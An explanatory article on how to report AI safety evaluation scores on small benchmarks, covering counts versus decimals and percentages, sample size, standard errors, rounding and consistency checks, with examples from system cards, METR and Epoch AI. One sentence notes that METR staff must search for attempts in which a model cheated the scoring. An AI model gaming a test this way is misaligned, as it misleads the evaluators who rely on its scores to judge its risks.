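# How to report AI safety evaluation results: decimals, percentages, sample size and uncertainty in small benchmarks

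## What is an evaluation score made of?

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something dangerous or tends to do something it should not. Common subjects are helping with biological weapons, breaking into computer networks, doing software work unsupervised for long stretches, and misleading users. Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run these tests around the release of a model and publish the results in a document called a system card or model report. Results also come from outside organisations such as METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a set of very hard mathematics problems.

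An evaluation score summarizes a model's results on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. Most readers never see the items. They see one number per model and use it to judge whether the model is more dangerous than the last one or has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Many safety benchmarks have a few dozen items or fewer. At that size, much of what a reader can conclude depends on whether the developer reports the score as a count, a decimal or a percentage, and whether it comes with a margin of error.

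### From one attempt to a published score

A task is one item in a benchmark, such as a question, a problem or a scenario. An attempt is one try by a model at one task, and a run is one pass through the whole benchmark, with one attempt at each task. In the simplest case, an attempt either passes or fails. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, is scored this way. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and earns 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong or missing. Organisations use these terms differently. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page for its current measurements, a "run" is a single attempt at a single task, and METR launches six runs per task.

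The outcomes together form a results grid, a table with a row for every task and a column for every model. Every summary score comes from this grid but leaves out some of its information. For example, METR's headline measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which the headline numbers alone could not have shown.

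An evaluation score is k divided by n, where n is the number of units counted and k is the number that succeeded. This share is a decimal between 0 and 1. The unit needs to be stated, because six attempts at each of 20 tasks make n = 20 if the unit is the task and n = 120 if it is the attempt.

In an invented example, models A and B each attempt the same 20 tasks once. Model A passes 9 tasks, a share of 0.45, and model B passes 12, a share of 0.60. The difference is 15 percentage points, the unit for a difference between two percentages. Passing one more or one fewer task changes a model's score by 1/20, or 0.05. This smallest possible change is the step. The following table sorts the 20 tasks by which models passed them.

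| Invented example: 20 tasks | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| **A fails** | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| **Total** | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The totals can be calculated from the four inner cells, but not the other way around. With scores of 9 and 12, the number of tasks that both models pass could be anywhere from one to nine. If a report gives only the two scores, readers can't tell these cases apart, which matters a great deal for deciding whether B is really the better model.

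### Why a score is an estimate

A score of "9 of 20" usually needs a margin of error, because people care about more than those 20 tasks and the model doesn't always give the same answer.

An evaluator who gives a model 20 hacking challenges usually wants to measure a wider skill than solving those 20. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explicitly assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. The "true" score is the share of the whole pool that the model would solve, and the published score is an estimate of it. A different draw could have given a different score, because it might have contained more or fewer tasks that are easy for this model.

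METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. It enlarged the task suite from 170 tasks to 228, and METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes while the estimate for one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random noise, and only a small part to new testing software. It also suspects that the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones. Such differences can arise because benchmark authors write the tasks they can think of and can afford, rather than drawing them at random. Miller's pool is hypothetical, and a margin of error based on it accounts for chance in which tasks are drawn but not for bias in how they are selected.

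Chance also enters through the model's answers. A language model normally picks each piece of its output partly at random, so that it may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on an older version of the benchmark with 48 problems, gives a neat case. GPT-5 Pro went through the problems twice and solved six each time, or 13%, but not the same six. Across both runs it solved eight different problems, so four fell both times and two more fell in each run only. The two scores were identical and the results behind them were not. (One of the runs went through the web app, so a difference in set-up may have played some part.)

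METR found that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and sometimes succeeds on the rest. Its score on a handful of such tasks would therefore depend on which ones were chosen and, for those it only sometimes solves, on luck in each attempt.

Miller shows how the choice of tasks and the model's answers each contribute to the variance of a score (the square of its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread). Let x be the model's chance of passing a particular task. The variance is the sum of two parts, divided by the number of tasks, n. The first part is the variance of x across the pool of tasks. The second, for pass-or-fail tasks, is the average of x(1 − x), the variation that remains for a fixed task. In Miller's illustration, x ranges evenly from 0 to 1, so the first part is 1/12 and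 the second is 1/6, and two thirds of the variance comes from the model's answers. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, if the variable third are coin flips, x is 1, 0.5 or 0 with equal frequency. The first part is then 1/6 and the second 1/12, so two thirds of the variance comes from the choice of tasks. Repeated attempts at the same tasks reduce only the second part's contribution, while more tasks reduce both.

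Graders add their own variation when marking requires judgement. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, also lists unpredictable hardware behaviour and randomness in the test environment as sources of variation.

If the invented evaluation were repeated many times, each time with 20 new tasks from the same pool, model A's scores would vary. The standard error is an estimate of the standard deviation of those scores, which is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. An analyst can calculate it from a single evaluation. For model A it is about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. If A's true share were exactly 0.45, it would pass exactly nine tasks in only about 18% of the repeats, and it would miss nine by three or more tasks, in either direction, in about 26%.

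A 95% confidence interval turns the same information into a range. Over many repeated samples, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, a paper on error bars for small benchmarks, note that people commonly misread this as a 95% probability that the true value lies in a particular interval. A Bayesian credible interval does have that meaning. Confidence intervals can be very wide. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR put the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours.

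### Why safety benchmarks are small

More tasks would narrow such intervals, as METR has said of its own. But as these counts show, small samples are common in the evaluations that safety decisions rely on.

| Benchmark | Number of tasks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Bioweapons knowledge questions, Claude 4 system card | 33 | Anthropic |
| Hacking challenges, same system card | 15 web, 22 cryptography, 9 server exploitation, 8 reverse engineering, 4 network | Anthropic |
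| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 43, of which 41 private | Epoch AI |
| Time Horizon 1.1 suite | 228, of which 31 take a human 8 hours or more | METR |
| LangChain tool-use test | 20 | Bowyer and colleagues |
| AIME 2024 mathematics competition | 15 | Bowyer and colleagues |

Some of these benchmarks provide fewer independent measurements than their task counts suggest. Epoch AI reports scores on the private FrontierMath problems unless it states otherwise, so a published Tier 4 score is based on 41 problems. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes its suite as about 230 tasks from about 80 families, each made up of somewhat similar tasks, so the 228 tasks are not all separate tests of skill.

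Benchmarks are small partly because good tasks take experts a long time to write and check. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, so only experts can write and check them. Experts can still miss errors, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7, leaving 43. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that law students annotated and experienced attorneys reviewed, at an estimated cost of around $2 million. They expect specialised benchmarks like this to have tens to hundreds of examples per task type, compared with hundreds or thousands in older general-knowledge benchmarks.

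Long tasks are also slow and expensive to run, with people or models. METR needs to know how long a person takes on each task, but it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in its January 2026 suite and relied on estimates for the other 26. Testing one model usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, partly because staff must look for attempts in which the model cheated the scoring. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that a separate METR test, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, had a budget of up to $10,000 per run.

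A score also depends on grading. Biosecurity staff at the consultancy Deloitte developed the 33 bioweapons questions in the Claude 4 system card, and outside experts marked the answers by hand, using a separate marking guide for each question. Anthropic had set its threshold of concern at 27 questions on which the model matched or beat human experts. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 both reached 17, and two earlier models had reached 18. Anthropic called the new result "slightly lower", but the difference is one question, and Anthropic itself rated the scoring as unreliable because humans did it. The ten-question gap to the threshold is much harder to explain by chance. The questions are private, and Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, observed that readers of the system card cannot tell whether the test requires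 simple recall or reasoning and planning.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update introduces much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's own researchers then score. The researchers found none of the designs useful. Every attempt at a task like this takes up scarce specialists' time.

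A large n is easy to reach when software can produce and mark the test sessions. For its honesty tests of Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another AI model review them. Samples are small when tasks need experts, days of work or careful marking, and tests for the most serious risks tend to need all three.

Splitting a small benchmark by difficulty makes its percentages even less reliable. On the eight reverse-engineering challenges in the Claude 4 system card, which ask a model to work out what a compiled program does, Claude Opus 4 solved 3 of 5 easy ones, neither of the 2 medium ones and the only hard one. In percentages, that is 60%, 0% and 100%. The model looks flawless at the hardest level because that level has only one challenge, and Anthropic allowed 30 attempts at each challenge.

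The oddity is easy to spot because Anthropic printed those results as counts. Model A's result in the invented example can correctly be written as "0.450", "45%" or "9 of 20", but only the count gives n, which a reader needs to work out the step between possible scores and the standard error. "45%" could also describe 450 passes in 1,000 tasks, where the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points instead of 11. "0.450" implies that the evaluation can distinguish 0.450 from 0.451, although on 20 tasks the next possible score is 0.500. Developers use all three forms, sometimes together. The biological-risk results in the Claude 4 system card include "17/33", "0.720" and "63% ± 13%". Before trusting or comparing these figures, a reader has to find out what Anthropic counted in each case and how many there were.

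## Should a score be written as a count, a decimal or a percentage?

The percent sign means "divided by 100", so 0.450 and 45.0% are the same number with the same three significant digits. Converting between them moves the decimal point two places, which changes how many digits follow it. An editor who asks for "two decimal places" will therefore get 0.45 from one author and 45.00% from another. Neither notation is more precise, so the choice between them depends on how easily people can read a score and calculate with it. Unlike either, a count such as "9 of 20" includes the sample size, n.

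### Calculating with decimals

Statistical formulas take probabilities between 0 and 1, so a score written as a decimal needs no conversion. In the invented example, model A's standard error is the square root of its pass rate times its failure rate divided by the number of tasks, or √(0.45 × 0.55 / 20) ≈ 0.11, which is on the same scale as its score of 0.45. If model B had a 0.60 chance of passing each of two unrelated tasks, its chance of passing both would be 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36. With percentages, 60 × 60 gives 3,600, which the analyst has to divide by 100 to get 36%.

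Percentages are no harder to subtract and average than decimals, but differences between them are easier to misread. If A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.60, B's score is 0.15 higher. "0.15 higher" has one natural reading, but "15% higher" could mean either that the gap between the scores is 15 percentage points or that it is 15% of A's score. The term "percentage points" makes the first meaning clear, but writers can easily forget to use it. A reader who assumes the second meaning will calculate B's score as 0.45 × 1.15 = 0.5175. On 20 tasks, that would be 10.35 passes, an impossible number that might reveal the mistake, but on 10,000 tasks it would be a plausible 5,175.

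*Summarizing Data*, a chapter of guidelines for medical authors (Lang and Secic, 2006), calculates relative change as the final value minus the initial value, divided by the initial value. In its example, a body temperature rises by 33% when it goes from 30°C to 40°C and falls by 25% when it returns to 30°C, although the change is ten degrees both times. The invented scores give the same two percentages.

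| Invented example: A passes 9 of 20, B passes 12 of 20 | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the shares | 0.60 − 0.45 | 0.15, or 15 percentage points |
| Relative rise in passes, from A to B | 0.15 / 0.45 | 33% |
| Relative fall in failures, from A to B | 0.15 / 0.55 | 27% |
| Relative fall in passes, from B to A | 0.15 / 0.60 | 25% |

All four rows are correct, and all four describe the same three tasks. (With so few tasks, chance may account for the difference however anyone writes it.)

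Whether a score reports passes or failures matters most when it is close to either end of the scale. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011), a news report from the American College of Physicians, describes an experiment in which researchers mailed questionnaires to all 1,431 doctors in Geneva (56% replied) and 1,121 recently hospitalized patients (65% replied). Everyone read about the same imaginary trial of an old drug and a new one, but the researchers varied the wording at random. One version said that 96% of patients survived on the new drug and 94% on the old. Another said that 4% died on the new drug and 6% on the old, a relative fall of a third. The wording changed how large people thought the benefit was, by about as much for doctors as for patients. People made the most accurate decisions when they were given survival, deaths and the relative reduction together.

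If a model goes from refusing 94% of harmful requests to refusing 96%, its developer could likewise describe the change as "a rise of two percentage points in refusals" or as "a third fewer harmful answers".

Relative figures aren't always worse, though. In *A randomized comparison of patients' understanding of number needed to treat*, researchers gave patients a baseline risk of disease and asked them to work out how a drug would change it. Among those who saw the relative reduction, 21% answered correctly, against 17% with the absolute reduction, 7% with a combination of formats and 6% with the "number needed to treat", which is how many patients must take a drug for one to benefit. The researchers concluded that patients do best with a relative reduction and a stated baseline, but about four in five still failed with that format, and its lead over the absolute reduction was only four percentage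 points. The poor result for the combined format is also hard to reconcile with the Geneva study, unless judging whether a drug helps is easier than calculating by how much.

An evaluation report needs the starting score in any case. Given "from 45% to 60%", a reader can calculate every row of the table above, whereas "up 33%" could also describe a rise from 3% to 4%.

### What readers understand

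The main argument for percentages is that people are used to them. Shoppers, taxpayers and voters often see percentages but rarely see a decimal between 0 and 1. *How Do People Choose Among Rational Number Notations?* attributes people's preferences among notations partly to percentages being easier to use. In its fourth experiment, people were generally more accurate with the notations they preferred.

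The familiarity of percentages can also distort how large a number seems. In *Lack of Integrated Number Sense Among College Students*, Schiller, Abreu-Mendoza and colleagues (2025) asked 220 undergraduates in one study and 183 in another to pick the larger of two numbers, sometimes in different notations, such as 2/5 and 0.25. About a quarter of the students tended to pick whichever number was a percentage. These students also did worse at fraction arithmetic and reported lower college admission test scores, so the bias may be rarer among specialists. In earlier work that Schiller and colleagues cite, undergraduates showed a similar bias with decimals, often placing 0.80 further along a number line than 0.8.

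Both findings are reasons to keep to one notation. The Claude 4 system card mixes notations, and a reader who sees percentages as larger than decimals could take its "63% ± 13%" for a higher score than its "0.720". For some readers, the zero at the end of "0.720" may instead make that score seem larger.

Some of this research favors counts, usually called "natural frequencies". *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomized trial on decisions about statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, and suggests that natural frequencies are likely to be the best way to present a treatment's effect. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 review on explaining the risk of broken bones, makes the stronger claim that people consistently find statements like "X out of 100 people like you" easier than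 percentages.

The evidence is mixed on whether people understand natural frequencies better than other formats. *What are natural frequencies?* (Gigerenzer, 2011) describes two publications from that year that reached opposite conclusions. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, found that people understand natural frequencies better than probabilities, while an article in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* found that natural frequencies are not the best format for the benefits and harms of treatment. According to NEJM Clinician, the researchers in the *Annals* trial randomly assigned nearly 3,000 US adults to one of five formats, including percentages, frequencies per 1,000 and combinations of the two, and asked each person 18 questions. The mean number of correct answers was between 13 and 14, so the format changed the mean by about one question at most.

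Gigerenzer, who introduced the term "natural frequencies" with Ulrich Hoffrage, traces the contradiction to how the term is defined. They use it for counts that break a group down step by step, such as "Of 20 tasks, A passes 9, and B passes 8 of those 9". This form gives readers an answer that many get wrong when they have to combine percentages. "9 of 20" is only a simple count, and there is less reason to expect it to be easier to understand than "45%". On this evidence, counts should help most in tables that cross two models' results, while readers of a single score will probably do about as well with either form.

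The size of n may also matter. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* found that 61% to 65% of cancer patients understood counts with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, but only 36% understood counts with large ones. So "9 of 20" is probably easier to understand than "450 of 1,000". All of these experiments tested students, doctors, patients or the general public, mostly on medical questions. None used an AI company's safety report, so officials or journalists reading one may respond differently.

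### What medical journals ask for

The better argument for counts is that they are exact and show the sample size. Medical authors have long had to describe very small groups of patients, and under their guidelines they should always give the count. Lang and Secic want the numerator and denominator with every percentage. For samples above 100, they recommend at most one decimal place, and below 100 only whole percentages. Below about 20, they suggest that authors consider giving counts instead of percentages. They illustrate the problem with an experiment on three rats, in which "33%" means one animal.

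Lang and Secic call the limit of 20 reasonable but arbitrary, and no statistical rule requires it. In *You Can Report Percentages with Small Samples, but Should You?*, the user research company MeasuringU treats percentages as entirely permissible even with fewer than ten people. The concern is the impression a percentage gives. A benchmark of 20 tasks is exactly at the limit, and four of the five sets of hacking challenges in the Claude 4 system card have fewer than 20 challenges.

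Arithmetic gives some support to the limit of 100. With fewer tasks, each additional pass raises the score by more than one percentage point, so no two counts round to the same whole percentage. A reader who knows n can then recover k. For example, 52% on 33 questions must be 17 correct answers. With larger samples, different counts can round to the same whole percentage. Polderman (2020), in *Editors should allow only significant digits*, gives the example of 237 and 238 successes out of 623, which both round to 38%. An author could separate them by writing 38.0% and 38.2%, but Polderman advises printing the counts if the difference matters, because counts are always accurate and percentages are approximations.

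He still sees a use for percentages. Few people can tell at a glance whether 237/623 is more than 165/465, but almost anyone can compare 38% with 35%. The same problem arises in AI evaluations when two benchmarks differ in size. Scores of 17 out of 33 and 9 out of 20 are easier to compare as 52% and 45%.

Many authors therefore print both the count and the percentage. JMIR Publications, a publisher of medical journals, uses the house style n/N (%), which gives the successes, then the total, then the percentage. Its example is "150/200, 75%", and model A's result would be 9/20 (45%). The publisher also tells authors not to add a zero after a whole number, so 50/200 is 25%, not 25.0%. Printing both forms takes a few extra characters and lets readers check one against the other, which is useful because JMIR Publications lists mismatched values among the common problems its staff find in manuscripts.

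Subgroups often cause such errors. Lang and Secic describe a sentence reporting that, of 1,000 men with heart disease, 800 had high cholesterol, and 250 of those 800 (31%) were sedentary. A hasty reader will take the 31% as a share of all 1,000. AI developers run the same risk when they split a benchmark by difficulty. Averaging Claude Opus 4's three reverse-engineering percentages (60%, 0% and 100%) gives 53%, but adding the counts behind them gives 4 of 8, or 50%. A reader who had only the percentages couldn't calculate the 50%.

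A count works only if each unit either passes or fails. If graders award partial credit, there is no number of passes, k, to report, and the nearest equivalent is the average score as a decimal with the number of units, n, beside it.

### A table for readers and a file for analysts

Rounding a score to a whole percentage shifts it by half a point at most, which is small next to the standard error of about 11 points on 20 tasks. *Too many digits* (Cole, 2015) discusses rounding in medical journals, where authors sometimes keep extra digits in case someone later includes their results in a meta-analysis, a joint analysis of several studies. Cole, a statistical reviewer for such journals, argues that presenting results as accessibly as possible and supplying raw data for later work are separate aims, and that the first takes priority if an author can't do both. He adds that the two may not conflict,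 since rounding errors are usually small compared with the differences between studies.

Cole's order of priority suits a system card, whose readers include officials and reporters who don't plan to do a meta-analysis. But a developer could avoid the choice by giving counts in the table and every score at full precision in a separate data file.

This reply is inadequate for pass-or-fail tasks. A score of "9 of 20" is already exact, and anyone can divide 9 by 20 to as many digits as they like. Analysts lack the results grid, which they can't reconstruct from the scores however precise those are, so a useful data file would have to list the outcome of every task.

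*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format for such files and a public database, both from the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who want to standardize the reporting of AI evaluations. Each record is a structured text file that software can read. It lists who ran the evaluation, the model, the settings and the score. It also has fields for standard errors, confidence intervals and sample size, and for whether a higher score is better, because 0.31 is a good result on some measures of toxic language but a poor one on a coding test. Contributors can attach a second file with one line per task, containing the prompt, the model's answer and its score. By May 2026 the database had results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

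The EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* lists grok-2-1212's score on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, as 0.038461538461538464. This is 1/26, as closely as the computer could store it, but it is also 2/52 and 3/78, so even 18 decimal places don't determine the sample size. A count such as "1 of 26" is shorter and includes the sample size. The datastore's format has a field for sample size, but Batzner and colleagues found it filled in only 30% of the time, averaged across the 31 source formats in the database.

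About 71% of the evaluation runs in the database came through alphaXiv, a website built around research papers. Batzner and colleagues note that papers are not machine-readable and that each uses its own reporting format. For these results, the printed table is the raw data, so if a paper gives a rounded score without n, the file will too. This strengthens the case for printing counts, which serve both of Cole's aims, rather than leaving exact results to a data file.

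Files with task-by-task results are much more useful. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared their results with the officially published ones, answer by answer. On one benchmark, the official records for a model contained empty answers, all scored as zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. On another, the two runs had used different test examples under the same benchmark name. Comparing only the overall scores might have revealed these discrepancies, but it could not have explained them.

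These files need checking as well. When the project's converter for one widely used testing program finds no numeric result for a task, it records a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect, which makes k too low.

The choice between decimals and percentages can cause errors in software. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to copy results to Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models. The file for Hugging Face needs only a benchmark, a task and a value. The guide's example value is 96.8, with no percent sign or sample size, though the file can include a link to the full record. A person will guess that 96.8 is a percentage, but a program that expects shares between 0 and 1 will be wrong by a factor of 100 unless someone has specified the scale. The full record prevents this error because it includes the range of possible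 scores, which is 0 to 1 for the GAIA entry.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, built on top of this database, that comes closest so far to meeting both of Cole's aims from one source. The tool presents the same records in one view for researchers and another for policy readers, and lets both trace a headline score to its origin. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" leads to a version of that mathematics benchmark called MATH-500. If the score comes from one attempt at each of 500 problems, the model got 497 right and 3 wrong, which is easier to picture than 0.994.

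The tool can only display what developers and evaluators have disclosed. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Such settings can matter more than the choice of notation. Batzner and colleagues mention that LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark when tested with different software.

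The format has begun to spread beyond its creators. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* records that developers of the website software have chosen it for their own AI test results. The format is still changing, and the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, from July 2026, lists 79 open comments on it and none resolved. One reviewer complained that the file doesn't distinguish an average over a whole suite of benchmarks from a score on a single benchmark, so his software has to guess.

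## How many decimal places suit a benchmark of about twenty tasks?

Two decimal places, or a whole percentage, are enough for a pass-or-fail benchmark of 20 tasks. The score can take only 21 values, in steps of 0.05. A third decimal place would always be zero, so writing "0.450" for model A in the invented example suggests a resolution of 0.001 when the actual resolution is 0.05.

Some of this false detail probably comes from software. Habibzadeh and Habibzadeh (2015) point out in *How much precision in reporting statistics is enough?* that statistical programs print results to a preset number of decimals, such as three, however rough the measurements are. Authors who paste the output into a table copy the extra zeros too. These zeros are harmless to a reader who knows n, and in a long column they can even help a reader work it out. If every score ends in 00 or 50, the benchmark probably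 has 20 tasks.

### When three decimals are too few

With 21 tasks, the third decimal is no longer always zero. Suppose one model passes two of the 21 and another passes one. Their scores print as 0.095 and 0.048, and a reader who subtracts gets 0.047. The true difference is 1/21, which rounds to 0.048. A table showing both scores and their difference would look wrong even though each number was rounded correctly.

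Rounding a score to d decimals moves it by at most half a unit in the last place. If one score moves up and another moves down, the errors add, so the difference between two printed scores can be off by up to one unit in the last place, or 10⁻ᵈ. With three decimals, that is a tenth of a percentage point, which should not change anyone's view of a 21-task benchmark. With whole percentages, it is a full point. For example, models that pass 10 and 11 of the 21 tasks score 48% and 52%, so the printed gap is 4 points when the real gap is 4.8.

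Rounding error matters more when samples are large and differences are small. In *Missing the point*, a study of decimal places in scientific journals, Barnett (2018) cites an abstract that gave 263 of 8,313 as 3% and 158 of 8,261 as 2%. From the percentages alone, the gap could be anywhere from almost zero to almost two points. The counts give 3.2% and 1.9%, a gap of 1.3 points.

AI evaluations can collect many results from a few tasks by having a model attempt each task many times. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists how the developers of 21 openly available models tested them on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems across its two papers. The number of attempts per problem ranged from 1 to 64, with seven models given 64. The smallest possible difference between two scores is 3.3 percentage points with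 one attempt per problem and about 0.05 with 64.

If a hypothetical model made 64 attempts at each of 20 tasks, it would make 1,280 attempts in total, and each success would add 0.00078 to its score. A model with 642 successes would score 0.50156 and one with 643 would score 0.50234, but both scores round to 0.502. In the discussion under Bigwood (2004), *Round to two digits*, one reader relays a statistician's argument that extra digits reduce the number of ties in data. Extra digits would separate the two scores above, because rounding created that tie. But with only one attempt at each of 20 tasks, two models that each pass nine have exactly the same score, so extra digits can't separate them.

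Rounding can also make a score appear to reach a threshold it missed. If a model succeeds in 99 of 200 attempts, its score is 49.5%, which rounds to 50%. A reader who knows the developer's threshold is 50% would then think the model had reached it.

### Recovering the count

How precise a printed score needs to be depends on how the reader will use it. A natural minimum is enough precision for a reader who knows n to work out k, the number of successes.

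A score printed to d decimals could have been any number that rounds to it, and those numbers cover a range 10⁻ᵈ wide. Neighbouring counts give scores 1/n apart. If 1/n is larger than 10⁻ᵈ, only one count can fall inside the range. So d decimals always identify k when n is below 10 to the power d. To find k, the reader multiplies the printed score by n and takes the nearest whole number: 0.048 × 21 is 1.008, so the model passed one task. When n is above 10 to the power d, there are more possible counts than printed values, and at least two counts must share one. (At exactly 100 tasks, two decimals still work, since every score is then exact.)

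A whole percentage is as precise as a share with two decimals, so this rule gives the same limit of 100 tasks as the medical guidelines. A percentage with one decimal works for fewer than 1,000 tasks. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports 6,390 results from nine models, each given 10 attempts per task. If every model attempted every task, that makes 71 tasks and 710 attempts per model. From a whole percentage, readers could work out how many of the 71 tasks a model had solved, but not how many of its 710 attempts had succeeded.

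For very large samples, the rule requires too many decimals. Barnett mentions a review of research funding which reported that 20% of 41,727 applicants were women, so the number of women could have been anywhere from 8,137 to 8,554. The review would have needed three decimals for readers to recover the exact number, and printing the count would have been easier.

The same arithmetic can expose mistakes. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to check whether an average of whole numbers is possible for a given sample size. In their example, 28 people rate a statement from 1 to 7 and a paper reports a mean of 5.19. The ratings must add up to a whole number, and a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18 while 146 gives 5.21, so 5.19 can't be right. They searched 260 psychology articles and found 71 with averages they could test. In 36 of those, at least one average was impossible.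 They asked for the data behind 21 articles, received nine sets, and confirmed at least one reporting error in each.

The check works especially well on small benchmarks. On 20 tasks, a score of 0.47 is impossible because nine passes give 0.45 and ten give 0.50. Only 20 of the 100 two-digit endings can occur, so the check would detect four out of five random misprints. With 75 tasks, it would detect only one in four. Larger samples need more digits for the check to work at all. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

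Whether a reader can recover the count also depends on how the author rounded the score. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, check whether reported machine-learning scores could have come from the experiments described. They take a printed 0.945 to mean anything from 0.9445 to 0.9455. They double the margin to 0.001 on either side if the score's author might have cut off the later digits or always rounded up. A reader with the same doubt about a two-decimal score can be sure of recovering the count only up to 50 tasks.

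Exact halves can also cause minor confusion. If a model solves one of eight challenges, its score is 12.5%, which most people round to 13%. The programming language R would print 12% because, as Brown and Heathers note, it rounds halves to the nearest even digit. Readers can still work out from either figure that the model solved one of eight, but someone comparing two tables might wonder which one has the error.

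### Partial credit and averages

The step is 1/n only if every unit is scored pass or fail and has the same weight. Partial credit makes it smaller. *Scoring Metrics*, a documentation page for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes a conversion that scores a correct answer as 1, a partly correct one as 0.5, and a wrong or missing one as 0. On 20 tasks, this halves the step to 0.025. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) gives the general form. If G is the smallest difference between two possible results on one unit, the average moves in steps of G/n, and a reader can test a reported average as long as G/n is larger than 10⁻ᵈ.

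Whole percentages can be too coarse for a small benchmark if each task is graded on a scale of several points. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes 30 advanced problems on which human experts award each proof a whole number of points from 0 to 7. The maximum total is 210 points, so each point is worth just under half a percentage point. Readers could recover the total only if the percentage were reported to one decimal place. The total still wouldn't show how each proof scored, since 14 points could come from two perfect proofs or from 14 proofs that earned one point each.

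One set of attempts can also produce scores with very different step sizes. *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on training groups of language models to work together, reports both "avg@64" and "pass@64" on the 30 AIME problems of each year. Avg@64 is the average success rate over 64 attempts per problem, so it moves in steps of 1/1,920. Pass@64 is the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, so it moves in steps of 1/30. If a table gives both as percentages to one decimal place, readers can't always recover the exact number of successes from avg@64, while whole percentages would be enough for pass@64.

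When an average is taken over the percentages of groups of different sizes, the amount one success adds depends on its group. The five categories of hacking challenges in the Claude 4 system card range in size from 4 to 22. If all 58 challenges were pooled, each success would add 1.7 percentage points. If the five category percentages were averaged instead, a success on one of the four network challenges would add 5 points, and a success on one of the 22 cryptography challenges would add only 0.9. The category results can combine in 165,600 ways but produce fewer than 20,000 different averages, so many combinations share the same average and extra decimals can't distinguish them.

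Fazekas and Kovács's method therefore handles 20 kinds of score when all the results come from one table of right and wrong answers, but only four when the scores are averaged over several datasets. *mlscorecheck* (2023), which describes the accompanying software, explains that averages involve too many possible combinations to try them all. An author who reports such scores has to print the count for each group.

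### Three ways to choose the digits

Choosing the number of decimal places to match the step between possible scores, which is 0.05 for twenty tasks, lets readers recover the number of passes. From scores of 0.45 for model A and 0.60 for model B, they can work out that the models passed nine and twelve tasks. But this choice doesn't show how far the scores would shift with a different set of tasks. Many statisticians and scientists prefer to match the digits to that uncertainty, so that readers don't mistake noise for information.

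In *How many of the digits in a mean of 12.3456789012*, Clymo (2013) tested this idea by drawing 8,000 random values from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 39.615 and a standard error of 1.33. The tens digit was always 3 or 4, and the units digit clustered around 9. In the tenths place, all ten digits were about equally common, so that digit gave almost no information about the true mean. Clymo's basic rule is to round the mean to the place of the standard error's first nonzero digit, keeping one more place in some cases.

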